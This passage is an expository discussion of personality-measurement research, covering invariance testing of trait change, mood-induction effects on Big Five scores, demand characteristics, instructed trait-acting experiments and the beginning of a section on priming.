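Verdam, who studies patient questionnaires, explains that the structural equation models used in invariance testing can separate how much of an observed change comes from recalibration, from the other two kinds of response shift, and from change in the thing being measured. In these models, recalibration usually appears as a changed intercept and the other two as changed loadings. The self-reports in the PEACH trial passed the metric test, which is some evidence that the loadings did not change, but the threshold used there caught only 64 percent of simulated violations.

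Recalibration is harder to rule out. An item's intercept changes if people reinterpret that item, but also if their behaviour changes only in the respect it describes. Both produce identical data, so we can't tell from a failed scalar test whether people became more sociable or began to judge sociability by a different standard.

### Evidence that would tell these explanations apart

Researchers could test the common cause by randomly assigning which facet people practise. Among volunteers who want to be more extraverted, half would get coaching in sociability and half in assertiveness, with the same app and amount of contact. If each group gained only on its own facet, the facets could be changed separately. If both facets rose in both groups, a common cause or a dense network would be more plausible. The closest study is an earlier two-week trial by Stieger and co-workers, which Olaru and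 colleagues summarize. People who chose to work on self-discipline gained more in it than in openness to action, and people who chose openness to action showed the reverse. But these facets belong to different Big Five domains, and participants chose which one to work on.

To test whether uneven effort explains the pattern, Olaru and colleagues suggest a questionnaire at the start that asks people how much they want to change on each facet the personality inventory measures. If people changed more on the facets they most wanted to change, uneven effort would be a good explanation. These wishes should matter less if people were randomly assigned facets to work on.

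To check whether response shift has changed people's standards, researchers could ask participants to rate the same short description of a fictional person before and after the programme. If the ratings changed, the participants' standards probably did too. *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing*, a review of methods, names anchor recalibration as one of the most suitable approaches. It deals directly with what people take the ends of the scale to mean, but the review notes that its developers considered it too difficult for participants to understand. Researchers could also avoid the questionnaire by recording behaviour. Olaru and colleagues recommend observers who have known the person for a short time but see them often, such as new friends at university. They also recommend matching the observer to the goal, for example by having colleagues rate conscientiousness.

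### The same test on age and on cognitive practice

Uneven change is also common where nobody has intervened. In *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets*, Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2015) compared 2,711 Estonians aged 18 to 91, in 12 age groups, on a 240-item inventory. They counted a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 as a failure. To check this threshold for false alarms, they shuffled the ages at random, and every facet passed the metric and scalar tests. With the real ages, all 30 facets and all five domains failed the scalar test. The falls for the domains ranged from 0.02 for neuroticism to 0.32 for openness.

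Some individual items changed with age in the opposite direction from their facet. Depression scores were slightly lower in older groups, but older people agreed more with "I have a low opinion of myself". Scores on the orderliness facet tended to rise with age, but older people reported spending more time looking for things they had misplaced, probably because memory declines. To see how much the choice of items matters, Mõttus and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each domain, each using a random quarter of the domain's items. The correlation between openness and age ranged from −0.46 to −0.03 across the middle 95 percent of versions.

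Coaching trials have the same problem. The PEACH gain in extraversion would be 0.89 if the inventory had only sociability items and about 0.16 if it had none. Two researchers could therefore evaluate the same programme with different respectable inventories and disagree about whether it works.

Mõttus and colleagues conclude that the Big Five domains and facets, at least as this inventory measures them, do not each reflect one coherent underlying trait. A defender of the traits could reply that the trait itself develops smoothly, while age also affects the part of each item that the trait does not explain. Mõttus and colleagues accept that this is plausible but object that nobody can test it, because researchers cannot measure the trait apart from its items. A seemingly stronger reply is that ageing is an extremely fat-handed intervention, which changes people's memory, health, work and family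 all at once. The study also measured everyone only once, so it cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in different periods of Estonian history. Even if the items had a common cause, they would hardly change in proportion to it over 70 years.

An experiment on intelligence tests avoids some of these problems because it followed the same people for four weeks. In *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes* (2015), Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues gave 477 psychology students four tests, then randomly assigned 170 to practise memory tasks, 114 to practise speed and attention tasks, and 193 to do nothing. All three groups improved by about the same amount when they retook the tests, so the practice sessions apparently added nothing to the effect of retesting. Requiring general intelligence to explain the gains worsened the model's fit, lowering the CFI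 from .986 to .905. Scores on the test of spatial relations rose by more than 0.65 standard deviations and those on abstract reasoning by almost nothing, although both tests loaded strongly on the common factor.

Students kept nearly the same rank on that factor, with correlations of about .98 or higher between the two rounds. So a factor can describe stable differences between people very well and still fail to explain how their scores change. The design complicates this conclusion, because students answered the odd-numbered items first and the even-numbered items four weeks later. Scores on a test could therefore have risen only because its even-numbered items were easier.

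Estrada and colleagues could tell that the uneven gains came from retaking the tests because they had an untreated group. Olaru and colleagues' reanalysis of PEACH had no such group for the full three months, because PEACH's waitlist lasted only four weeks. This matters less for extraversion, since people with other goals answered the same questionnaire on the same dates and did not show the pattern.

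Other studies of cognitive training have had conflicting results on whether the gains are general. Colom, Román and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive n-back training does not improve fluid intelligence at the construct level*, found that practice on a demanding memory task improved scores on individual tests but not the underlying ability. Estrada and colleagues cite a study by Schmiedek and co-workers in which 204 adults improved on the underlying factors after practising twelve tests. They also quote the intelligence researcher James Flynn, who argued that large gains on many complex tasks would matter even if they failed the invariance test. Similarly, someone who wanted more friends and became more sociable got what they wanted, even if their extraversion as a whole did not change.

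### What passing the test would show

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Participants' expectations, like a dense network with feedback, can produce the proportional changes that a common cause predicts. A participant who believes the coaching has made them more extraverted may raise each answer by an amount that depends on how extraverted the statement sounds. Those increases would be roughly proportional to the loadings, but their common cause would be the participant's belief about the programme. A small trial can also pass because it has too few people to detect uneven changes.

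Researchers also disagree about whether passing a measurement invariance test shows that a questionnaire measured the same thing in both groups. John Protzko randomly assigned 1,500 people to a questionnaire about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word, and reported that the two sets of answers passed as a single scale. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) examines this experiment and four others and defends the test. Even the test's defenders need other evidence to establish that the answers have a common cause, because the test compares how answers relate to one another and doesn't measure the trait separately.

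## Induced moods and their effect on personality questionnaires

A bad mood can push many answers on a questionnaire in the same direction, much as a change in a trait would. To measure this effect, researchers induce a sad or happy mood in people and then give them a personality inventory. The mood passes within about an hour, too short a time for a lasting tendency to change, so a shift in the trait scores must have another source.

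### Statements, films, music and memories

In 1968 Emmett Velten asked participants to read sentences he had written about the self and try to feel the mood they suggested. A typical gloomy one was "I have too many bad things in my life", while the control group read neutral facts such as "Utah is the Beehive State". *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Velten's study, participants who read cheerful sentences reported a better mood, wrote more words per minute and talked more during the tests than the other groups, but the groups did not differ significantly on a perceptual task.

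Researchers have since used film clips, sad or happy music, photographs, and vivid recall of a personal event. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) list the weaknesses of these methods in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* Recall is hard to standardize because everyone remembers something different, and it can bring back a trauma. Velten's sentences may make people think about sad things without making them sad. Films are easier to standardize, but they take concentration, which makes them unsuitable for some patients.

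It is unclear whether the Velten sentences add much to the change in mood. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues had 445 people watch a video clip online and then listen to music. During the music, some read Velten sentences, while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. The two groups' moods did not differ significantly afterwards. The clip and the music may have left little for the sentences to add, but an earlier laboratory study also found no difference between Velten sentences and simple instructions to feel anxious or sad. That study had only 15 people per condition, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

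### How strong the moods are and how long they last

*Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) pooled 250 effects from 11 procedures. A film or story worked best for both raising and lowering mood, especially when the researchers told participants to get into the mood. Imagination, music and Velten sentences lowered mood about as well as a film without that instruction, but were much worse than films at raising it. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. Among the procedures for raising mood, films and personal memories had effects above 0.9, while music without instructions and jokes had effects below 0.5.

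The table gives effects on mood in standard deviations, leaving out the direction.

| Induction | Negative mood | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|
| All procedures (Joseph and colleagues) | 1.59 | 0.91 |
| Film clips, rated pleasantness (Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues) | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| Film clips, rated arousal (Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues) | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| Film and music, online (Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues) | 1.28 | 1.35 |

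These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, and they are probably overestimates. *Web-based mood induction* (2007) reports a reanalysis of Westermann and colleagues' data. The average correlation between induction and mood was .37 (d of about 0.80) in papers written to test an induction, and .48 (d of about 1.09) in papers that used one to study something else. The gap probably exists because many journals won't publish a study of, say, how mood affects memory if the mood induction failed. In an online experiment from the same article, Velten sentences and photographs worsened people's mood but did not improve it, and recalling personal events did neither.

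Most of these figures come from people's ratings of their own mood. Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects on behaviour, though still above zero.

Researchers have seldom measured how long the moods last. In *Valence Lasts Longer than Arousal*, people who had watched negative film clips still reported feeling worse after a computer task than those who had watched positive ones. The unpleasant feeling outlasted the excitement. A personality inventory takes several minutes to fill in, so the mood may fade while people answer.

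### A sad film and the Big Five

Querengässer and Schindler (2014), in *Sad but true?*, tested 98 people in Germany. Their average age was 22, and about 70 percent were psychology students. Each person filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire twice, about a month apart, once after a mood induction and once after a neutral film about people with extraordinary skills. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sad or happy mood induction, and varied which session came first and whether the items ran forwards or backwards.

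The sad group watched ten minutes of the film *Philadelphia*. They then had three minutes to imagine sad scenes from their own lives and intensify any physical reactions they noticed, while Barber's *Adagio* played. The happy group saw a report on the fall of the Berlin Wall, in which a divided family reunites, and heard Mozart. Before each questionnaire, the researchers asked participants to describe their personality in general, as accurately as they could.

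Each trait score is the sum of twelve answers on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much people's scores after the induction differed from their own scores after the neutral film.

| Trait | Sad group (53 people) | Happy group (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +3.78 (d = 0.34) | −0.53 |
| Extraversion | −1.36 (d = 0.13) | +1.40 |
| Agreeableness | −1.17 (d = 0.14) | +0.38 |
| Openness | −0.50 | −0.29 |
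| Conscientiousness | +0.74 | +0.05 |

After the sad film, people answered almost four of the twelve neuroticism items one step higher on average. This shift of 0.34 standard deviations is close to the average change of 0.37 in the 207 treatment studies that Roberts and colleagues pooled, but it was for the worse and took about 15 minutes instead of 24 weeks.

The comparison with the neutral film is flawed because the researchers also asked people in that session to think about their own strengths and weaknesses, which alone could have changed how they described themselves. Comparing the sad and happy groups avoids this problem, since both went through the same steps with different material. The two groups' scores moved apart significantly on neuroticism (P < .01) and extraversion (P < .05), but not on agreeableness (P = .10).

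Querengässer and Schindler conclude that sadness affected the scores and happiness did not. This looks right for neuroticism, but extraversion shifted by almost the same amount in both groups, −1.36 after sadness and +1.40 after happiness. Only the drop was significant, mainly because the happy group was smaller and its changes varied more. All nine people excluded for missing answers had been in the happy group. The evidence that sadness lowered extraversion and agreeableness is also weak, with P values of about .04 and .05 in a study that ran several such tests.

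The neuroticism result is much firmer, but it doesn't show how the induction worked. Sad people may treat their current feeling as information about how they usually feel. But participants had also just spent three minutes thinking of sad scenes from their own lives, and those memories may have made them more likely to agree that they often feel low, whatever their current mood. In Eronen's terms, the induction is fat-handed, because it changed both people's mood and the memories they had in mind. A sad film without the personal memories would have tested the effect of mood more cleanly.

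The effect may also depend on how settled a person's view of themselves is. Querengässer and Schindler cite 1995 experiments by Constantine Sedikides in which mood changed people's ratings of behaviours they had previously called uncharacteristic of themselves, so mood may matter less for the traits a person considers central.

### Patients during and after depression

A film can produce only mild, brief sadness. Hirschfeld and colleagues (1983), in *Assessing personality*, studied clinical depression by giving patients personality inventories while they were depressed and again a year later, when some had recovered completely and others had not. Depression strongly influenced scores for emotional strength, interpersonal dependency and extraversion, which changed more in the recovered patients. Rigidity, activity level and dominance did not change with recovery.

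In both studies, mood mostly affected the scales closest to emotion. Researchers cannot assign recovery at random, so patients who recovered may have differed from the others in ways that also changed their personality, and a real change in personality may have helped them recover. The film study assigned students at random to watch a sad film, and no one's lasting tendencies changed in a quarter of an hour. But its results may not apply to people who have been ill for months.

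### What a mood effect implies about a trait score

A simple model separates the two sources of a change between two measurements:

change in score = change in trait + b × change in mood + noise

Here b is the number of standard deviations the score moves when mood moves by one. A researcher who has only the questionnaire knows only the left-hand side, and the same total can come from a large change in the trait or from none. This ambiguity matters in practice because the film study suggests that b is not zero for neuroticism, even when people are explicitly told to describe themselves in general.

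The studies also allow a rough estimate of b. If the sad film shifted mood by about 1.3 standard deviations, as Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues' inductions did, and neuroticism by 0.34, then b is about a quarter. At that rate, the placebo patients in the paroxetine trial, whose depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, should have dropped by about 0.3 in neuroticism, which is within the confidence interval around the 0.18 they reported. The patients on paroxetine, who improved by 1.6, should have dropped by about 0.4, half of the 0.8 they reported. On this estimate, mood explains the placebo group's result but only part of the drug's. The calculation assumes that improvement in depression lowers neuroticism scores at the same rate that a sad film raises them, which nobody has shown.

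Mood is a smaller problem for studies that only rank people. The standard deviations that Querengässer and Schindler report imply that the sad group's neuroticism scores in the two sessions correlated at about .83, close to the .80 or so that Soto and John found for ordinary retests eight weeks apart. The sad film therefore raised the average score without changing people's order much. This fits with the journal editorial *Personality Disorders in the Depressed*, which argues that clinicians can assess personality during a depression and that the results bear on prognosis and response to treatment. The order would probably be less stable among patients, though, because their depressions differ in severity, while the students all saw the same film.

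Querengässer and Schindler recommend recording people's emotional state before they fill in a personality questionnaire, so that researchers can allow for it. In a treatment study, this correction can remove part of the real change, because if therapy makes someone less neurotic, their mood should improve as a result.

### Participants who want to help

The shift in neuroticism might come from participants responding to what they think the researcher expects, rather than from sadness. Someone who has watched a man dying of AIDS while sad music plays, and then gets a questionnaire about feeling tense and depressed, can guess what the researcher is looking for. The psychiatrist Martin Orne called such cues demand characteristics. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) opens with a 1908 passage about the subject's "ready complacency and cheerful willingness to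 assist the investigator". In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), Orne summarized his point that the subject is an active participant, whose view of the whole situation may profoundly affect what they do.

Orne had evidence of this willingness. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes how people kept doing an obviously pointless task for hours because it was part of "an experiment". Orne also asked people to pretend to be hypnotized, and some of them fooled trained hypnotists.

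In a simulator control, some people get the same cues as the real participants but not the treatment, and they pretend to have had it. If they behave like the real participants, the cues alone could explain the result, though this doesn't show that they did. Critics of Velten's procedure have argued that his participants were only playing along, and Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues report that tests of this have given mixed results. They also cite the defenders' reply that people who can fake a mood when asked won't necessarily do so unasked.

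Another remedy is a cover story, such as presenting the film and the questionnaire as two unrelated studies. *Demand characteristics in psychological research* (Hypnosis and Suggestion) notes that social psychologists especially favored misleading participants about a study's purpose. Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects when participants did not know the purpose of the experiment or when researchers controlled for demand characteristics in some other way. This suggests that some of the reported mood is compliance, but people who know they are supposed to become sad may also try harder and succeed.

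Researchers can also record things that people are unlikely to adjust on purpose. Velten timed how fast his participants wrote and made decisions. The film study of how long moods last recorded breathing, heart rate, skin conductance and the activity of the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. Mood inductions have smaller effects on behaviour than on self-reports, but the effects on behaviour are not zero, so Westermann and colleagues conclude that demand characteristics explain only part of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because writing speed is also a less sensitive measure of mood than asking people how they feel.

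Work since 2020 has blurred the distinction between real and faked effects. A framework that psychologists published in 2022 separates participants' awareness of the hypothesis, their motivation to go along with it and their strategy for doing so. It also stresses that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences. For example, a participant who tries to feel sad because the experimenter wants it may end up really sad. This is harmless in a study of mood and personality scores, because the researcher needed participants to be sad, but it becomes a problem if they also adjust their answers to the personality items.

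Querengässer and Schindler think participants are unlikely to have faked the results. They argue that faking would have required detailed knowledge of the hypotheses and the questionnaire, and that it would not explain why only the sad film had significant effects. The first argument is weak because the sample was mostly psychology students and the link between sadness and an item about feeling depressed is easy to guess. The second is better, but people may find it more obvious that a sad person should score high on neuroticism than that a happy one should score low. Simulators who only read a description of the film and the music could help test this too. If their neuroticism scores rose by about four points and their conscientiousness scores did not change, the published pattern would no longer be evidence against demand characteristics.

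### What a manipulation check can and can't establish

Querengässer and Schindler asked participants to rate the statement "Right now I feel very sad" (or "happy") from 0 to 6, once before the personality items and again at the end of the questionnaire. The share giving at least a 4 fell from 80 to 52 percent in the sad group and from 85 to 55 percent in the happy group. The mood was wearing off as participants answered, so the effect on neuroticism might have been larger with a shorter questionnaire.

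We can't tell from the check whether the films caused these feelings, because the researchers left it out of the neutral session. The sad film probably worked, since perhaps few students feel very sad on an ordinary day. The happy film's effect is less clear. Querengässer and Schindler cite the high ratings as evidence that it worked, but they also suggest that most people are happy anyway. If so, many of the 85 percent might have given the same rating after the neutral film. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues used a better check, measuring both sadness and joviality before and after the induction, in neutral groups as well.

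Even a well-designed mood check can miss some changes in how people feel. Joseph and colleagues found that inducing a negative emotion also reduces positive ones, and films change arousal as well as pleasantness. With only one item about sadness, a researcher can't tell whether neuroticism scores rose because people felt sadder, less happy or more agitated.

The mood check may also affect the answers that follow it. Rating "Right now I feel very sad" draws participants' attention to the feeling. They may then blame it on the film and set it aside when they describe their personality, or they may feel bound to answer later items like a sad person. The rating also hints strongly at the purpose of the study. Asking at the end avoids these effects, but the mood may have faded by then. Researchers could give the check to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' trait scores,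 or they could test the induction on a separate group beforehand.

Dropping participants who fail the mood check can create a false result. In Querengässer and Schindler's study, people high in neuroticism stayed sad for longer (r = .37), and extraverts stayed happy for longer (r = .30). If the researchers had kept only those who still felt the intended emotion at the end, the sad group would have contained more neurotic people and the happy group more extraverted ones. The groups' personality scores would then have differed even if the films had not changed anyone's answers.

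## Telling people to act out a trait

In some experiments, researchers tell people how to behave, usually with a short list of adjectives such as "bold" and "talkative", and then ask how they feel. This is roughly the reverse of showing people a sad film, which changes their feelings and leaves them free to behave as they like. Most of this work concerns extraversion, because extraverts report more positive feelings than introverts do, and psychologists wanted to know whether introverts who behaved like extraverts would feel better too.

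### Ten minutes as an extravert

In *An Intraindividual Process Approach to the Relationship Between Extraversion and Positive Affect*, Fleeson, Malanos and Achille (2002) first had 46 students record their behaviour and feelings in diaries five times a day for 13 days. Every student who sent enough reports felt happier when behaving in a more extraverted way. But diaries can't separate the effect of behaviour from that of the situation, since a good party might make someone both talkative and happy.

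The researchers therefore held the situation fixed. They recruited 47 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on an extraversion scale, and brought them to the laboratory in groups of three. Each student took part in two discussions of up to ten minutes, one about what would be most useful after a plane crash in Minnesota and one about parking on campus. Before one discussion, the student read an instruction to act bold, talkative, energetic, active, assertive and adventurous. Before the other, the instruction was to act reserved, quiet, lethargic, passive, compliant and unadventurous. The order was random. After each discussion, the students rated themselves and the other two members of the group.

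| Average rating | Acting extraverted | Acting introverted |
|---|---|---|
| Own extraverted behaviour | 5.71 | 2.21 |
| Own positive feelings | 5.16 | 2.34 |
| Positive feelings, as the others saw them | 5.28 | 2.63 |
| Enjoyment of the discussion | 5.18 | 3.08 |

The gap in positive feelings is more than two and a half standard deviations, about twice the average effect of the mood inductions that Joseph and colleagues pooled. But it is the difference between two opposite instructions, with no neutral condition. Introverts followed the instruction to act extraverted as well as extraverts did, and their mood improved as much.

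The wording of the instructions probably inflated the effect. The mood questionnaire asks people how "active" and "enthusiastic" they have felt, and the students had just read instructions to act either active and energetic or lethargic and passive. Some of them may have been reporting only that they had followed the instructions.

The ratings by others are a check on this, but not an independent one, because the observers were the other two members of the group, who were following similar instructions and had seen the person act both ways by the second discussion. The two observers' ratings of the same person correlated at .82 across both conditions, but only at .23 when that person was acting extraverted. They could easily tell energetic behavior from lethargic behavior, but they hardly agreed on which of the energetic people were happiest.

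Spark and O'Connor (2021), in *State extraversion and emergent leadership*, used a larger sample and added a control group without instructions. They analyzed 300 business students who solved a problem in groups, with 53 acting extraverted, 55 acting introverted and 192 behaving as they normally would. Another 301 students only rated the people with instructions. Both introverts and extraverts came across as leaders to their peers when they acted extraverted, so the acting was convincing enough to change how others saw them. The mood changes that Spark and O'Connor highlight came from acting introverted, which made extraverts and people in the middle of the scale feel worse, but not introverts.

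Fleeson and McNiel extended the method to neuroticism in 2006 by telling people to act neurotic in one discussion and emotionally stable in another. People felt more negative emotion when they acted neurotic. The link between acting out a trait and having the feelings that go with it therefore holds for neuroticism as well as extraversion.

Acting extraverted also changes the conversation, because a person who speaks up gets answers, and being answered is pleasant. *Quality of social experience explains the relation between extraversion and positive affect* (2015) reports that people's sense of having contributed to the discussion accounted for up to 70 percent of the effect of acting extraverted on positive feelings. This figure is correlational, since nobody was randomly assigned to feel that they had contributed.

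*Personality and Affective Forecasting* (Zelenski, Whelan and colleagues, 2013) found that introverts underestimate how much they will enjoy acting extraverted, which may explain why they don't do it more often. Another possible explanation is that acting out of character is tiring. *Would introverts be better off if they acted more like extraverts?* (Zelenski, Santoro and Whelan, 2012) tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Introverts who had acted extraverted did no worse than usual, but extraverts who had acted introverted did worse.

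### A week in character

Ten minutes with strangers in a laboratory is weak evidence about daily life. *Costs and Benefits of Acting Extraverted* (Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie, 2019) randomly assigned 147 people to follow one of two instructions for a week. The wording comes from Wilt, Sun and colleagues, who include all three researchers. One group had to act "in a bold, talkative, outgoing, active, and assertive way" with other people as much as possible. The other group, which the researchers called a sham intervention, had to be unassuming, sensitive, calm, modest and quiet. Participants did not know the study's real aim or what the other group was doing. Their phones asked them six times a day how they were behaving and feeling. The researchers also had data from 76 people in an earlier study who answered similar questions without being given any instruction.

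On average, people who acted extraverted had more positive feelings and felt more authentic than the sham group. The British Psychological Society (BPS) article *"Act more like an extravert" intervention has "wholly positive" benefits for many* (2018), citing the preprint, reports that the extraverted group had more positive feelings than the 76 people given no instruction only when they looked back on the week, not in the moment. So part of the momentary advantage over the sham group may come from that group feeling worse after a week of being quiet and modest.

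More introverted participants gained less in positive feelings, reported more negative feelings and tiredness, and felt less authentic. In The Conversation's *Happiness hinges on personality*, members of the team wrote that introverts "did not appear to benefit at all", which is a little stronger than the paper's abstract, where their gains are described as weaker. According to BPS, introverts did have more positive feelings in the moment but didn't report them afterwards. Their tiredness and extra negative feelings also showed up only in retrospect. The researchers mention memory bias as a possible reason, since introverts expect not to enjoy acting extraverted. Introverts also increased their extraverted behaviour less than others did, so they received a smaller dose of the intervention.

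The sham group also complicates the comparison. Being quiet is normal for an introvert but out of character for an extravert, and in the laboratory extraverts were the ones worse off after acting introverted. If the sham instruction lowered extraverts' mood but not introverts', extraverts would seem to gain more from acting extraverted even if both gained the same. This can't explain why introverts told to act extraverted reported more tiredness than introverts in the sham group, so some of the drawbacks for introverts may be real.

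Other trials have not found this drawback for introverts. *Enacted Extraversion as a Well-Being Enhancing Strategy in Everyday Life* (van Allen, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports three week-long studies in which people added only 15 minutes of assigned behaviour a day for five days. Those who acted extraverted felt better at the time than those who acted introverted or did a control task, with no strong evidence that extraverts benefited more. *Is There a Price to Pretending?* (2026) reports that substantially more studies fail to find a downside to acting out of character than find one. Introverts may have avoided the drawback in van Allen and colleagues' studies because they acted extraverted only briefly each day, whereas Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues asked for the behaviour in every interaction.

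### The same people in both roles

Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020), in *Experimental Manipulation of Extraverted and Introverted Behavior and Its Effects on Well-Being*, had 131 students act extraverted for one week and introverted for the other, in random order. To make the two roles equally attractive, they described extraverted behaviour as talkative, assertive and spontaneous, and introverted behaviour as deliberate, quiet and reserved, and told students that each was good for them. Each student listed five specific plans for the week and got three reminders by email.

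The students in this trial also filled in Soto and John's inventory and the extraversion items from another inventory, the NEO, at the start and after each week. The table shows the change over each week, in standard deviations. The students rated their behaviour only after the first and second weeks, so the behaviour figures show the change when they switched from one role to the other.

| Measure | Extraverted, week 1 | Extraverted, week 2 | Introverted, week 1 | Introverted, week 2 |
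|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted behaviour over the past week | – | +1.53 | – | −1.24 |
| Positive feelings | +0.30 | +0.67 | −0.56 | −0.54 |
| Negative feelings | −0.67 | −0.32 | −0.21 | +0.33 |
| Trait extraversion (Soto and John) | +0.12 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Trait extraversion (NEO) | +0.11 | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Students' positive feelings rose in the week they acted extraverted and fell in the week they acted introverted, whichever came first. In the first week, when they were coming from their ordinary lives, acting introverted lowered positive feelings by more (0.56) than acting extraverted raised them (0.30). The effects did not depend on how extraverted the students were to begin with.

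Negative feelings fell during the first week both in students told to act extraverted and in those told to act introverted. Margolis and Lyubomirsky suggest that students felt better because the instructions had promised a benefit. Without the introverted group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of acting extraverted.

The trials and laboratory experiments are good evidence that behaviour typical of a trait can cause some of the feelings that go with it. Researchers assigned the behaviour at random, often comparing the same people in the same setting. Most people can act this way on request for at least ten minutes, though introverts found a week of it harder. The instruction is still fat-handed in Eronen's sense, because it changes how other people respond and what participants expect, as well as how participants act.

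### Did the trait change?

The students' behaviour ratings changed by well over a standard deviation, but their trait scores changed by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The changes in trait extraversion were statistically reliable (P = .003 for the difference between extraverted and introverted weeks on Soto and John's scale), but small compared with the change of about 0.5 standard deviations that PEACH's participants reported after three months.

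Revelle (2007) would say that the trait did not change, because he holds that experiments don't alter traits but combine with them to affect a person's current state. If a trait is a distribution of states, as Fleeson proposed, the distribution did shift, but a one-week shift would barely affect an average over months. The small change in trait scores fits this. Students who described themselves honestly and gave the past week the same weight as any other week would raise their scores slightly.

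Margolis and Lyubomirsky urge caution about the personality results because there are two other possible explanations. The students may have answered mostly from memories of the past week, although the items ask what kind of person they are. Or they may have felt they ought to report being talkative because they had agreed to be.

Mood could also account for part of the change. In the sad-film study, a mood shift of perhaps 1.3 standard deviations lowered extraversion scores by 0.13. At the same rate, the better mood of the extraverted weeks would raise extraversion scores by 0.03 to 0.07, which is 25 to 60 percent of the rise in the table. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured mood differently.

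None of this shows whether the effect outlasts the instruction. Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues took their last measurements at the end of the instructed week. In the crossover trial, the students who began with the extraverted week were back to about their starting level of trait extraversion a week later, but by then they had spent seven days trying to be quiet. A third week without instructions would have helped, because if people had stayed somewhat more talkative, that would have been a first sign of a change in the trait. Hudson's students and PEACH's participants practised for months, so the coaching trials are better evidence of lasting change, despite their other problems.

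Wilt and colleagues' work on authenticity suggests how people might come to believe they have changed. In their studies, introverts and extraverts alike felt more like themselves when acting extraverted, and positive feelings explained nearly all of this link in daily life. Wilt and colleagues propose that people may take feeling good as a sign that they are acting like themselves. Someone who reasons this way after a cheerful week of acting extraverted might describe themselves as more extraverted without trying to please the researcher.

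### Answering an inventory in character

Researchers can also tell people only how to answer a personality inventory, without asking them to behave differently. In a faking study, volunteers fill in the inventory once honestly and once as if they badly wanted a job. In a role-play study, they read a description of someone and answer as that person would. People can generally do both, which is one reason employers are wary of personality tests. A persona prompt gives a language model much the same instruction.

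Pretending can shift scores far more than treatment does. Someone with the average neuroticism score of 3.10 in the invented trial can pretend to be the calmest person alive and score 1.00. The standard deviation is 0.7, so their score falls by 3 standard deviations in a few minutes. Paroxetine lowered neuroticism by about 0.8 standard deviations in eight weeks. The students in Fleeson and colleagues' experiment, who acted the part before rating their behaviour, moved by more than three standard deviations between roles. A large change in scores is therefore not evidence that an intervention had a deep effect.

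Role-players' answers can also correlate across items in the way honest answers do, so checking for that pattern may not reveal role-play. Suppose 200 students each read about a different fictional person, some shy and some outgoing, and answer the four extraversion items from the earlier example as that person would. The students know that outgoing people tend to like parties, have friends and speak up in groups, so their answers to the items will correlate, and a factor analysis will find an extraversion factor. Its loadings will reflect how strongly the students associate each statement with being outgoing.

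These answers could even pass the invariance test, as could answers shaped by a coached participant's expectations. If the researcher made every fictional person more outgoing, the descriptions would be the common cause of the higher answers, even though no student had become more outgoing.

Faking a good impression should disturb the structure more. When everyone aims at the same ideal, their scores cluster near one end, and the remaining differences depend partly on how hard each person is trying. Someone who tries hard will seem calm, organized and kind all at once, so traits that are largely separate in honest answers should become more closely correlated. A blurred structure could therefore be a sign that a group is faking, but a clean one would not show that a group had answered honestly, because its members might all have been playing different parts well.

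The crossover trial, in which students rated their behaviour while playing two opposite roles, provides less evidence on this question than it appears to. Requiring equal loadings and intercepts at both times hardly worsened the fit of the behaviour scale, with falls in the CFI of 0.005 or less. But on each occasion half the students were acting extraverted and half introverted, so the test could not have detected a distortion that both roles caused on both occasions. The model also fitted the full behaviour scale badly to begin with (CFI = .767).

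The students' ratings on words that weren't in their instructions are more informative. When Margolis and Lyubomirsky repeated the analysis without the four items that overlapped with the adjectives in the instructions, behaviour still shifted by 1.21 and −1.11 standard deviations. A student who had promised to be talkative also reported being less shy, which makes it less likely that students were only repeating the instructions. They still may not have felt less shy, because anyone who understands "talkative" can work out how a talkative person would rate their own shyness.

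Coherent answers from someone told to act out a trait therefore show that the person understands the trait. An actor who is neither fearful nor reclusive can answer all sixty items of an inventory as a fearful recluse would. Whether a person has the trait depends on how they behave when nobody has asked them to play a part.

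## Priming experiments and their failed replications

Someone who answers a personality questionnaire in character knows which trait to show. In a priming experiment, the researcher tries to bring out a behaviour without asking for it, for example by putting words about rudeness or old age into what looks like a language test. Social psychologists reported many such effects in the 1990s and 2000s, some of them large, but independent researchers who repeated the experiments have mostly found no effect.

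### From words to behaviour

A prime is a cue that makes related ideas come to mind more easily. The clearest evidence is that people recognize "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after an unrelated word such as "cat". The usual explanation is that the mind links related concepts, so activating one partly activates those linked to it.

This word-to-word priming, also called semantic priming, is robust, partly because each person can see many related and unrelated pairs. Suppose people respond 40 milliseconds faster after a related word, and their average speeds differ with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If separate groups see the related and unrelated pairs, the effect size is 0.4, and researchers need about 200 people to detect it reliably. If everyone sees both kinds, and people's two averages correlate at .9, the effect size for the change within a person is about 0.9,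 and a dozen people are enough. Most experiments on social behaviour can't test each person in both conditions, because they measure something a person does only once, such as leaving the laboratory for the first time.

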